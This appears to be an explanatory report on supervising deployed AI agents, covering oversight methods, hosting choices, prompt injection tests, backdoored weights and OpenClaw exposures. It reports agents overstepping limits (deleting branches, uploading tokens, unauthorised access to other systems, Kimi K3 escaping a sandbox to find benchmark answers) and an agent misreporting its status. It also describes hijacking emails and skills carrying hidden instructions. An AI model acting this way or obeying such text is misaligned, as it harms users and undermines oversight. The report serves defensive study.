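# Human oversight of deployed AI agents: security, cost and accountability

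## AI agents and the people who supervise them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves the next step to the user, an agent can run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money, and it decides which of these its goal requires. Human oversight of agents means setting their limits, following what they do, stopping them when necessary and correcting the results. Software developers were the first to adopt agents, through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Software work still made up nearly half of the agent actions sampled for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and most of the evidence on supervision also comes from software work.

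### From a goal to a tool call

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorize the expense and submit it through the company's system, and then works through these steps in order. Suppose the system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it pauses and asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the employee agrees, the agent reads the policy, revises its plan and carries on.

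A language model only produces text, so it never touches the expense system directly. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent divides the work between the model and the software around it, known as the harness. The harness sends the model the user's request, general instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command or reading a file. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message and control goes back to the user.

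A deployer can check an agent's actions in the harness, which can refuse a tool call, hold it until a person responds, or record it. The agent's closing message is less useful for this because, as Bolin points out, a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, and the message only describes those changes.

Definitions of "harness" vary. Anthropic uses the word for the instructions and guardrails under which a model works, such as a rule never to submit an expense without confirmation. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it more widely, as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and keeps track of its work. The wider definition suits supervision better because this software can fail too. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and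 colleagues (2026) scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents. In 26 of those runs, a content filter at the model's provider had shut down the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### The people involved

The developer builds the model or the agent product. The deployer, an organisation or a private person, puts the agent to work and sets its limits. The user gives it tasks, and the overseer supervises what it does. In the receipts example these might be Anthropic, the employer, the travelling employee and someone in the accounts department. The agent also affects outsiders who had no say in how it was built, used or supervised, such as a customer whose records it alters by mistake.

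The person using an AI agent is very often also the person overseeing it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this double role is a large part of what makes oversight difficult. An employee who wants expenses filed must also approve the agent's actions, judge whether it chose correctly and anticipate the consequences. Many approval requests in a row cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to what they are approving. This is a position paper that draws on earlier automation research and reports no new experiment, but its main point, that having a person present does not make oversight reliable, is hard to dispute.

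Supervisors cannot do all the work of oversight themselves. Under *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers should build the oversight interfaces and the mechanisms that make an agent pause for human input. Deployers should choose forms of oversight that suit their circumstances and the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. Where one agent hands work to others, the operator of the coordinating layer should keep the whole chain under supervision.

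### Why agents take harmful actions

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's March 2026 account of how the company screens its coding agent's actions, distinguishes four causes.

An agent overreaches when its action exceeds what the user asked for or authorised. The cause Anthropic knows best from its own incidents is overeager initiative, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further towards it than the user would approve. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code store after misinterpreting an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and one that attempted to change the structure of a live database. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like ordinary problem-solving, and they may not break any technical limit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed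 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One had given an agent access to an entire workspace and asked for changes to a single project. The agent also changed other projects, which it had permission to do but the user had not requested.

An honest mistake is a misjudgement about what an action will affect. For example, an agent might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. Wang and colleagues describe a case from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. They also traced 95 other failed runs. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and in 72% of the runs the log contained evidence against the error before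 the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often errors occur, and a language model did the annotation. Still, the fact that errors tended to enter early is a reason to check an agent's work before it finishes.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent will read, meaning to turn it against its user. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox where one email contains an order to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address. This can happen even when the user has phrased the task perfectly. The harm an attacker can do depends on which tools and data the agent can reach.

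The last cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, although it tests each model for it. Anthropic has since published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Unauthorised access alone does not establish the cause, because an overeager agent looking for a password to finish its task can issue the same command as an agent with a hidden aim.

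Blocking the command prevents the harm in all four cases, so the distinction matters mainly afterwards, when someone has to decide what to change. A clearer instruction may prevent a misunderstanding, but it will do much less against text that an attacker wrote to override instructions.

### Four forms of oversight

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents when nobody prescribes a method. The developers reported using limits set in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. These categories partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same technology company as the researchers.

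Limits set in advance include settings, written instructions and lists of forbidden actions. One developer kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete, while another left everything at the default. In the receipts example, the agent might be allowed to read the shared drive but not to submit a claim without confirmation.

In joint planning, the person and the agent draft the plan together and break the task into small parts before the agent runs any of it. The developers put effort into planning so that they would have less to fix later. They struggled to judge how much to spell out, because an agent may lack information that any colleague would take for granted.

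Live monitoring means following the agent's log or its written reasoning and stepping in when something goes wrong. These developers rarely did it, and the researchers suspect that small, quick tasks made it seem unnecessary. When someone noticed an error midway, steering the agent back often failed. One developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

The supervisors discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. They read the changes and ran tests, which they found slow because they had not written the code. After each correction, they read all the code changes again in case the agent had altered something elsewhere.

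The survey by Salerno and colleagues found much more live intervention than the earlier interviews did. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the relevant questions, 69.2% reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping agents during work. Practitioners also reported checking the result at the end (52.3%), setting limits in advance (50.5%) and letting the agent run with little active monitoring (40.2%). The answers overlap, so many people evidently switch between these habits depending on the task. The difference from the earlier interviews is probably smaller than it looks, because a person can stop an agent that has clearly gone wrong without having followed its log.

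### What oversight requires

Any of these forms of oversight can be ineffective. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) names four conditions for effective oversight, developed alongside fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The overseer must know enough about what the system can and cannot do, observe its actions sufficiently, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time.

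In the receipts example, knowledge means being aware that the agent may misread a blurred photo, and observation means seeing each receipt next to the amount the agent entered for it. The overseer has control if the agent cannot submit a claim without being asked, and can intervene in time if the company lets them withdraw a claim before it pays. Intervention depends on the other three, because an employee who sees only the message "expenses submitted" has no reason to press a cancel button.

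Passi and Singh find that developers tend to provide intervention, and at times control, but neglect knowledge and observation. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Raw records are no substitute for that account because they can be very long. In one run of Magentic-One, the five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

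Even an expert can miss an agent's error by checking only the result. In the biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly's data for the whole group instead of averaging the values for each fly and then across the group. By chance, the figures fell within the accepted range, and the team found the error only when they retraced the procedure.

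Samir Passi co-authored this study, the developer interviews and the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so their agreement does not amount to three independent findings. The failed runs that Wang's group traced separately support one point, that evidence of an error is often in the record but goes unused. Passi and Singh also warn that an overseer without these conditions ends up being blamed for failures that others helped cause.

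### Supervision in deployed systems

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, December 2025) gives the broadest early picture of agents in actual use. It draws on 20 interviews with development teams and a survey that ran from July to October 2025. Its main figures cover 86 systems in production or pilot use, though few respondents answered every question.

Among the 60 systems with data on human intervention, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the sequence of work beforehand. One agent for insurance approvals, for example, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. Teams gave up some capability to make their agents more predictable.

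Pan and colleagues also report that 74% depended primarily on human evaluation. The question received 31 answers and allowed several choices, and 52% also named a second model as judge. Evaluation here means checking whether the output is correct, both during development and in use, so the figure does not mean that people approved three quarters of the agents' actions. In the interviews, every team that used a model as judge also kept people involved. Some sent low-confidence cases to experts and checked a sample of the rest.

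Respondents came largely from the researchers' own professional networks, and agents have gained autonomy since then. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. Among the longest one in a thousand stretches, the time rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so the growth came from a small number of ambitious uses.

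People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and long-standing users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when needed. The interruptions show that some people are watching, but not how many errors went unnoticed.

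Anthropic studied nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. It found signs of human involvement in 73% of them and judged 0.8%, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any review that customers carried out later. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks, at 67% of tool calls compared with 87% for the simplest. Anthropic suggests that one likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

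## Choosing where the model runs

A deployer has to decide whose computers will run the model before deciding which actions need approval. This choice determines which outsiders can read the agent's work and so could notice that something has gone wrong. For example, withholding a clinic's patient records from the developer prevents it from leaking them, but also from screening them for hostile instructions.

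### Four hosting arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hosts the model, and the harness sends requests over the internet to the developer's servers. Each request contains all the text accumulated so far, so the developer receives both what the user typed and the files and emails the agent has read.

A developer's model can also run inside the deployer's account with a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company's machines then process the data, often under a contract that already covers the deployer's other systems. The terms determine whether the developer sees any of the data. The clauses on abuse monitoring are worth reading closely, because nobody can investigate misuse without some access to what users wrote.

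Some developers will install a closed model on the deployer's own site. Data and logs stay there, but the deployer cannot inspect or alter the model. The developer still decides which versions exist and, through the licence, how long the deployer may use them.

The last option is to run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on machines the deployer controls. The deployer then takes over all the developer's duties, including some it may not have known about.

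| Arrangement | Who sees the data | Who keeps the logs | Who filters misuse | Who updates the model | Who can cut off service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's hosted service | The developer | The developer, and the deployer through its harness | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Developer's model in the deployer's cloud account | The cloud company, and the developer if the terms allow it | The deployer, and the cloud company if the terms allow it | The cloud company and the developer, as their terms divide it | The developer releases versions and the cloud company offers them | Either company |
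| Developer's model on the deployer's site | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer, with any filters the developer supplies | The deployer installs what the developer releases | The developer, through the licence |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer | No outside company |

A contract can change most of these usual positions. The deployer needs its own logs under every arrangement. A developer's servers record the text that goes into and out of the model, but the harness carries out the tool calls, so only the deployer's side has a full record of what the agent did.

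People often say that an agent "runs locally" when only the harness does. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a self-hosted gateway that connects a language model to messaging apps, a browser, files and stored sessions. All of that can be on a laptop while the model that reads the messages runs in a data centre. The deployer can find out where the model runs by checking the address to which the harness sends its requests.

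Choosing an open-weight model does not by itself keep data private, because another company may be running it. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, customers could use this Chinese open-weight model through the company's own apps and programming interface from the day it was announced in October 2026, before the weights were released. Anyone who uses the model this way sends their data to Moonshot. Other companies also host open-weight models for a fee. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one such model, DeepSeek V3.1, received 97.5 million queries within four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts.

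### What a private model protects and what it gives up

A private model here means one that runs on machines the deployer controls, whether the weights are open or sealed. Its most obvious benefit is confidentiality. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a test report from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists private hosting first among the benefits of open weights. But private hosting protects data only from the developer or cloud company, not from the agent's own tools or an intruder on the deployer's network. Jin and colleagues note that OpenClaw's stored transcripts can hold sensitive information long after a task has ended, so a deployer that keeps all the logs must also protect them.

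Continuity is another reason to self-host. A hosted agent stops if the developer closes the account, withdraws the product or has an outage. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that no company can take back open weights once someone has downloaded them.

The deployer also controls the model version, so an organisation that has spent weeks testing an agent can keep using exactly the model it tested. Hosted services partly match this with pinned versions, which SemiAnalysis used when it compared closed models with open ones. However, a pinned version is available only as long as the developer keeps serving it.

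But a deployer that runs the model itself may lose the provider's monitoring. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests, while Moonshot cannot control how people use its published weights. Such monitoring mainly serves the public, but it may also help a deployer whose account someone has stolen.

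A deployer that builds its own agent around a local model can also lose screening for prompt injection. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic checks web pages, files and other tool results on its own servers for hidden instructions before the agent reads them. The deployer has to supply an equivalent check or do without one.

The developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness for all its customers at once. A deployer that hosts its own model has to learn of the problem, obtain new weights if anyone has made them, and test the agent again. The developer cannot recall weights it has released, which helps continuity but also keeps flawed copies in use.

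A deployer can avoid these losses by running its own filters, reviewing its own logs and following security notices, if it pays for the hardware and staff. Many small organisations will not, so the protection included in a hosted service is more valuable to them than it appears from a list of features.

### Resistance to prompt injection

The best comparisons come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It calls these attacks "agent hijacking". In September 2025 it published results for three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents running on the most secure of the three, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on US frontier models. In a simulated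 environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials.

A deployer cannot work out from that ratio how often either group failed, and all the models are now old. The four US models in the evaluation included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight, so CAISI was comparing DeepSeek with American developers more than open models with closed ones. In the announcement, the US Commerce Secretary said that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. In July 2026, CAISI published hijacking results that were much more favorable to another Chinese model, which weakens any suspicion that the earlier test was meant to support the Secretary's message.

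CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI put each agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid attacks in them. For each combination of model, attacker task (four in all) and hiding place (three), it used practice cases to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then tested that attack on fresh cases. A real attacker could prepare in the same way. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

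CAISI then used an automated system that searches for new attacks that work against a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the closed US models. This part covered only one attacker task and one hiding place, with five runs, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Still, the two results together show why a perfect score against known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who keeps trying.

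The comparison also reflects the safeguards around the models, not just the models themselves. CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' additional safeguards, as ordinary customers would get them. It ran the open-weight models on its own cloud servers without additional safeguards, as someone who downloaded them might. This is the right comparison for a deployer that plans to add no safeguards, but it doesn't show how much of the difference a deployer could make up with its own filter, or whether a hosted version of GLM-5.2 would do better. Newer open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after these tests.

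Closed models are also vulnerable to hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and did not consistently fall as capability rose, so a deployer cannot infer a model's resistance to prompt injection from a general leaderboard.

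CAISI and its partners also tried successful attacks on models other than the original target. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. An attack developed against a leading hosted service may therefore also work against someone running a less robust model. Open weights also help attackers, because someone who knows which model a clinic uses can download it and practice attacks in private for as long as they like, whereas practice attacks on a hosted model pass through the developer's servers.

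### A clinic with a local model

Suppose a clinic has an agent that reads incoming email, looks up the patient's record and answers routine questions. The clinic runs both an open-weight model and the harness on a server in its own building, so no developer receives any patient records.

A clinic receives an email that looks like a query from another practice. Below the signature, the sender has written in white text on a white background that the clinic is moving to a new records system and that its AI assistant should send the files of the last twenty patients to the address given.

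The harness fetches the email and passes its text to the model, including the paragraph that no human reader would see. The model receives the clinic's instructions and the stranger's as parts of one text, and may fail to tell them apart. If it follows the stranger's instructions, it returns a tool call to read twenty records and another to send them. The clinic has granted the agent both tools, so the harness carries out both calls. The records leave through the clinic's own mail server and look like ordinary correspondence.

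The local model keeps patient information from the developer, as the clinic intended, but it does not stop records from reaching the mail tool. Jin and colleagues list emails and documents among the ways to attack an agent like OpenClaw, and the theft of files and credentials among the attacker's aims. They also warn that injected text can survive in an agent's stored sessions and influence later work, so the clinic would have to clear the agent's stored history as well as delete the email.

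With a hosted model, the developer's screening might have caught the hidden paragraph, or the model might have ignored it. The contest results suggest that the clinic should not count on either. A rule in the harness would help wherever the model runs. For example, it could let the agent write only to the address in the patient's file and require staff approval for any attachment. If the clinic can take only one precaution this month, it should restrict the mail tool before it moves the model.

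### Altered weights

A clinic that downloads a model also has to know that it has the right one. Anyone can modify open weights and publish the result under a similar name. One common modification, "abliteration", changes the parameters so that the model stops refusing requests. CAISI tested no such versions, so its findings on GLM-5.2 do not apply to them. A malicious publisher could also train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, then leak data or write insecure code.

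The basic precaution is to download the model from the developer's own page and compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer publishes. Changing even one parameter changes the checksum. Files in some older formats can also run code on the computer that loads them. After installation, the agent should not have permission to write to the folder that holds the weights.

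Many self-hosting users run compressed versions of a model, which store each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. A compressed file never has the same checksum as the original, so the original's checksum cannot verify it. CAISI used an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. It then repeated two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published scores and got matching results, which ruled out a faulty setup and serious damage from compression. A deployer can repeat this check at little cost. It will catch a broken copy or a wrong setting, but not a hidden trigger, because a model with a trigger can score normally on every test that does not contain it.

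Self-hosting an exact copy of a model keeps data away from its developer, but the copy still reflects the developer's training choices. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the pattern appears to come from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's service, as TechRepublic observes.

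### The capability gap

Organisations considering a private model usually ask how much ability they would give up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

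On 3 December 2026 the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. A deployer that freezes a version for stability also falls further behind each day.

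Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

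Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. Similarly, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 looked competitive on the benchmarks in its developer's report but did worse on several that the report left out.

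GLM-5.2 came much closer to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public benchmark than on an unpublished one. CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Developers haven't seen a deployer's own tasks either, so a short trial on those tasks will be more informative than any of these benchmarks.

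For the clinic's correspondence, a gap of three or even eight months hardly matters. The size of the best open models is more likely to be a problem. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would need about three terabytes of memory for the weights alone. An organisation without that much memory will run a smaller model, and the published gaps for the leading models will not apply to the smaller one.

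### Misuse and hacking ability

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot filter requests later, so it has to build in any limits before release. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments in which the model learned by trial and reward, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability.

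Constantin reports results from Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of the new model trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts lowered the score by less than ten percentage points, while the rest of the new training raised it by far more, which suggests that much of the skill comes with being good at code. The cuts also did little to limit what was already available, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

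AISI had Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, attack three simulated networks. Even after the cuts, Kimi performed about as well as Mythos. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and Martin adds that the testers did not have to modify it or trick it into cooperating.

Refusals are an unreliable safeguard in other open-weight models too. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious questions CAISI asked, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software. DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when NIST's testers used a common trick to get round its refusals, compared with 8% for the US models. A deployer that gives its staff such a model has to decide which requests to block, and enforce those limits outside the model.

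The hijacked agent at the clinic needed only a mail tool and no hacking skill, so cuts like Moonshot's would not have protected the patients. Hacking ability matters more when an agent runs into a technical barrier. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. A deployer that runs such a model on its own network has to assume that the agent may be able to exploit any unpatched machine it can reach.

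## Securing an agent on one's own machines

A self-hosted agent may be able to reach other machines on the deployer's network, and strangers may be able to reach the agent. Both risks became visible with the self-hosted personal agent OpenClaw because so many people installed it so quickly. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it as Clawdbot in December 2025, according to *Don’t get pinched*, a warning from the security company Kaspersky. In late January 2026 it collected over 20,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub in a single day. Anthropic objected to the similarity between "Clawdbot" and "Claude", and within a week the project had become Moltbot and then OpenClaw.

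### What OpenClaw can reach

Jin and colleagues divide OpenClaw into a gateway, a runtime, tools, skills and stored sessions. The gateway runs all the time and stays connected to WhatsApp, Slack and other messaging services. If the owner sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to move a dentist's appointment, the gateway receives it, checks whether the sender may give the agent orders, and passes the text on. Anyone who takes over the gateway can therefore use everything behind it.

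The runtime and the tool layer act as the harness, which queries the model and carries out its tool calls. OpenClaw's tools can open files, run commands, send messages and operate a browser. If the owner is already logged in to the dentist's website in that browser, the agent can act there as the owner without knowing the password. Kaspersky notes that OpenClaw needs full access to the operating system and the command line for all its functions to work.

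A skill is an add-on for a particular kind of task, such as booking appointments. It consists of a text file of instructions and sometimes code. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit, investigated four OpenClaw cases from January and February and found that skills written by strangers ran with all the agent's privileges and could write directly into its memory.

The agent's memory consists of files on the owner's computer that also hold its settings. According to MITRE, OpenClaw stored the owner's commands, text from web pages and the output of skills in the same way, with no expiry date and no label showing which to trust. This helps injected text persist after the task in which the agent read it. The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated this with a malicious web page that made the agent save hidden instructions for later sessions, which let an outsider keep sending it commands.

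### Counts of exposed installations

By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. But Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable services, reported in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that anyone on the internet could reach 21,639 installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. It searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it missed installations whose titles already used the newest name, OpenClaw, and those whose owners had put them behind a protective tunnel.

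Most of these installations required a token, a secret code, before a visitor could do anything. Far fewer had no authentication at all. Kaspersky reports that one researcher found nearly a thousand of these in late January. Another researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, obtained access keys, Slack accounts and months of chat history from such an installation, and he could send messages as the owner and run commands with full administrator rights.

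At least 30% of the installations Censys found appeared to run on Alibaba's cloud, although Censys warns that its scans may cover some networks better than others. Many "self-hosted" agents were therefore on rented servers, where a careless setting does more harm than on a home computer. A rented server often has a public address from the start, while a home computer usually sits behind a router that blocks incoming connections.

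Later counts are higher, but they measure different things. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports that the security company Bitsight saw more than 30,000 installations between 27 January and 8 February. That total can include installations that were online for only part of the 13 days. SecurityScorecard found more than 135,000, as Constantinescu (2026) reports in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. Counts published earlier the same day were much lower, and the increase is probably due partly to a wider search as well as to new users.

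An article on longform.social gives a Censys count of 63,070 for 31 March and calls it a fall of about 53% from SecurityScorecard's figure, but the two companies searched in different ways, so the difference does not establish a decline. The March figure is nearly three times Censys's own January count, though that comparison is also uncertain because Censys may have changed its method. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* reports the largest number, more than 250,000 installations on a public list. Each entry records whether the installation is active and whether it requires a login, so the total is not a count of agents that a stranger could control.

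These figures are good evidence that many owners left OpenClaw open to the internet against the project's advice. They do not measure how many of those owners were harmed.

### How a local service ends up on the internet

Every computer has an address, 127.0.0.1, that it uses to connect to itself. Programs often treat connections from this address as safe, on the assumption that anyone using the computer has already logged in. Kaspersky describes how this went wrong with OpenClaw, which gave such connections full access without requiring a password.

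A problem arises when the owner wants to use the agent from elsewhere and installs a reverse proxy, a program that accepts requests from the internet and passes them to a service on the same machine. The gateway then receives every request from the proxy, which runs on the same computer. Unless the owner has configured both programs to keep track of where each request began, the gateway treats a stranger's requests as the owner's. Neither program is broken, and the owner sees nothing unusual because the agent works remotely as intended.

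Owners can also expose the gateway more directly by setting it to listen on all of the computer's network connections, and some installations do this by default. OpenClaw's current guidance, *Security*, describes the defaults as conservative but lists exceptions. One is that the ready-made container images, which run the agent in a partly separated environment, listen on an exposed address. Owners who choose a container for safety therefore have to set up authentication as well.

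Around the same time, researchers reported a flaw that could expose an agent even if it accepted only local connections. Techzine explains that a malicious link could steal the owner's token and give an attacker full control of the agent. The owner's browser runs on the same computer as the gateway, so a web page open in that browser may be able to send the gateway requests. According to MITRE, an attacker could then switch off the agent's confirmation prompts and run commands outside its sandbox. Permission prompts that can be switched off through the gateway therefore offer no protection once an intruder controls it.

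A deployer that also runs its own model has a second service to protect, the model server. Ollama, for example, runs open-weight models and answers requests from other software. A stranger who reaches only the model server can't send the owner's email, because the harness holds the tools. But the stranger can use up the owner's computing power and, depending on the settings, may be able to delete or replace the agent's model. If the harness and the model run on the same machine, no other machine needs access to the model server.

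Owners should not assume that their agents will go unnoticed. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) describes automated probes for names such as "claude", "openclaw" and "huggingface" that began reaching a network of monitoring sensors on 10 March 2026. The probes all appeared to come from a single address, so they are weak evidence of widespread interest among attackers, but one scanner is enough to find an open service.

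### Malicious add-ons

Users share OpenClaw skills through a public registry called ClawHub. It held around 6,000 skills when Kaspersky described it, and nobody checked the uploads. Between 27 January and 1 February 2026, attackers published over 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub, and users downloaded them thousands of times. The malicious skills posed as trading bots, financial assistants or tools for managing other skills.

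They came with long, professional-looking documentation. The installation guide told users to install "AuthTool", a supposedly necessary utility that stole passwords, cloud credentials and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. Since the victims ran this program themselves, restricting the agent's permissions would not have helped them.

Other malicious skills target the agent. A skill consists largely of instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker can hide a malicious instruction among them, and the agent may carry it out with all its privileges. *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers examined a skill named "What Would Elon Do?" Their scanner found nine problems, two of them critical. The skill silently sent data to an outside server and contained text meant to make the agent bypass its own safety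 rules.

Someone had pushed that skill to the top of the public repository. MITRE describes a separate demonstration in which researchers exploited weaknesses in the registry's interface to make a poisoned skill look trustworthy, and it recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. A community tutorial by Datawhale nevertheless recommends looking at a skill's install count and rating. It gives better advice in suggesting that owners check who wrote the skill and whether it asks for permissions that its function does not need. The tutorial also suggests installing a skill that scans other skills, but the owner would have to vet that one first.

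### The Binance theft

Someone who takes over an employee's computer can gain control of a company's AI tool, even if the company is careful about strangers. On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the theft involved one of the company's own AI tools. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, which North Korea denies.

The campaign began in June. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) says the download was a fake copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, which the engineer found through a search advertisement. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials,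 but by then the attackers had learned his role and who his colleagues were.

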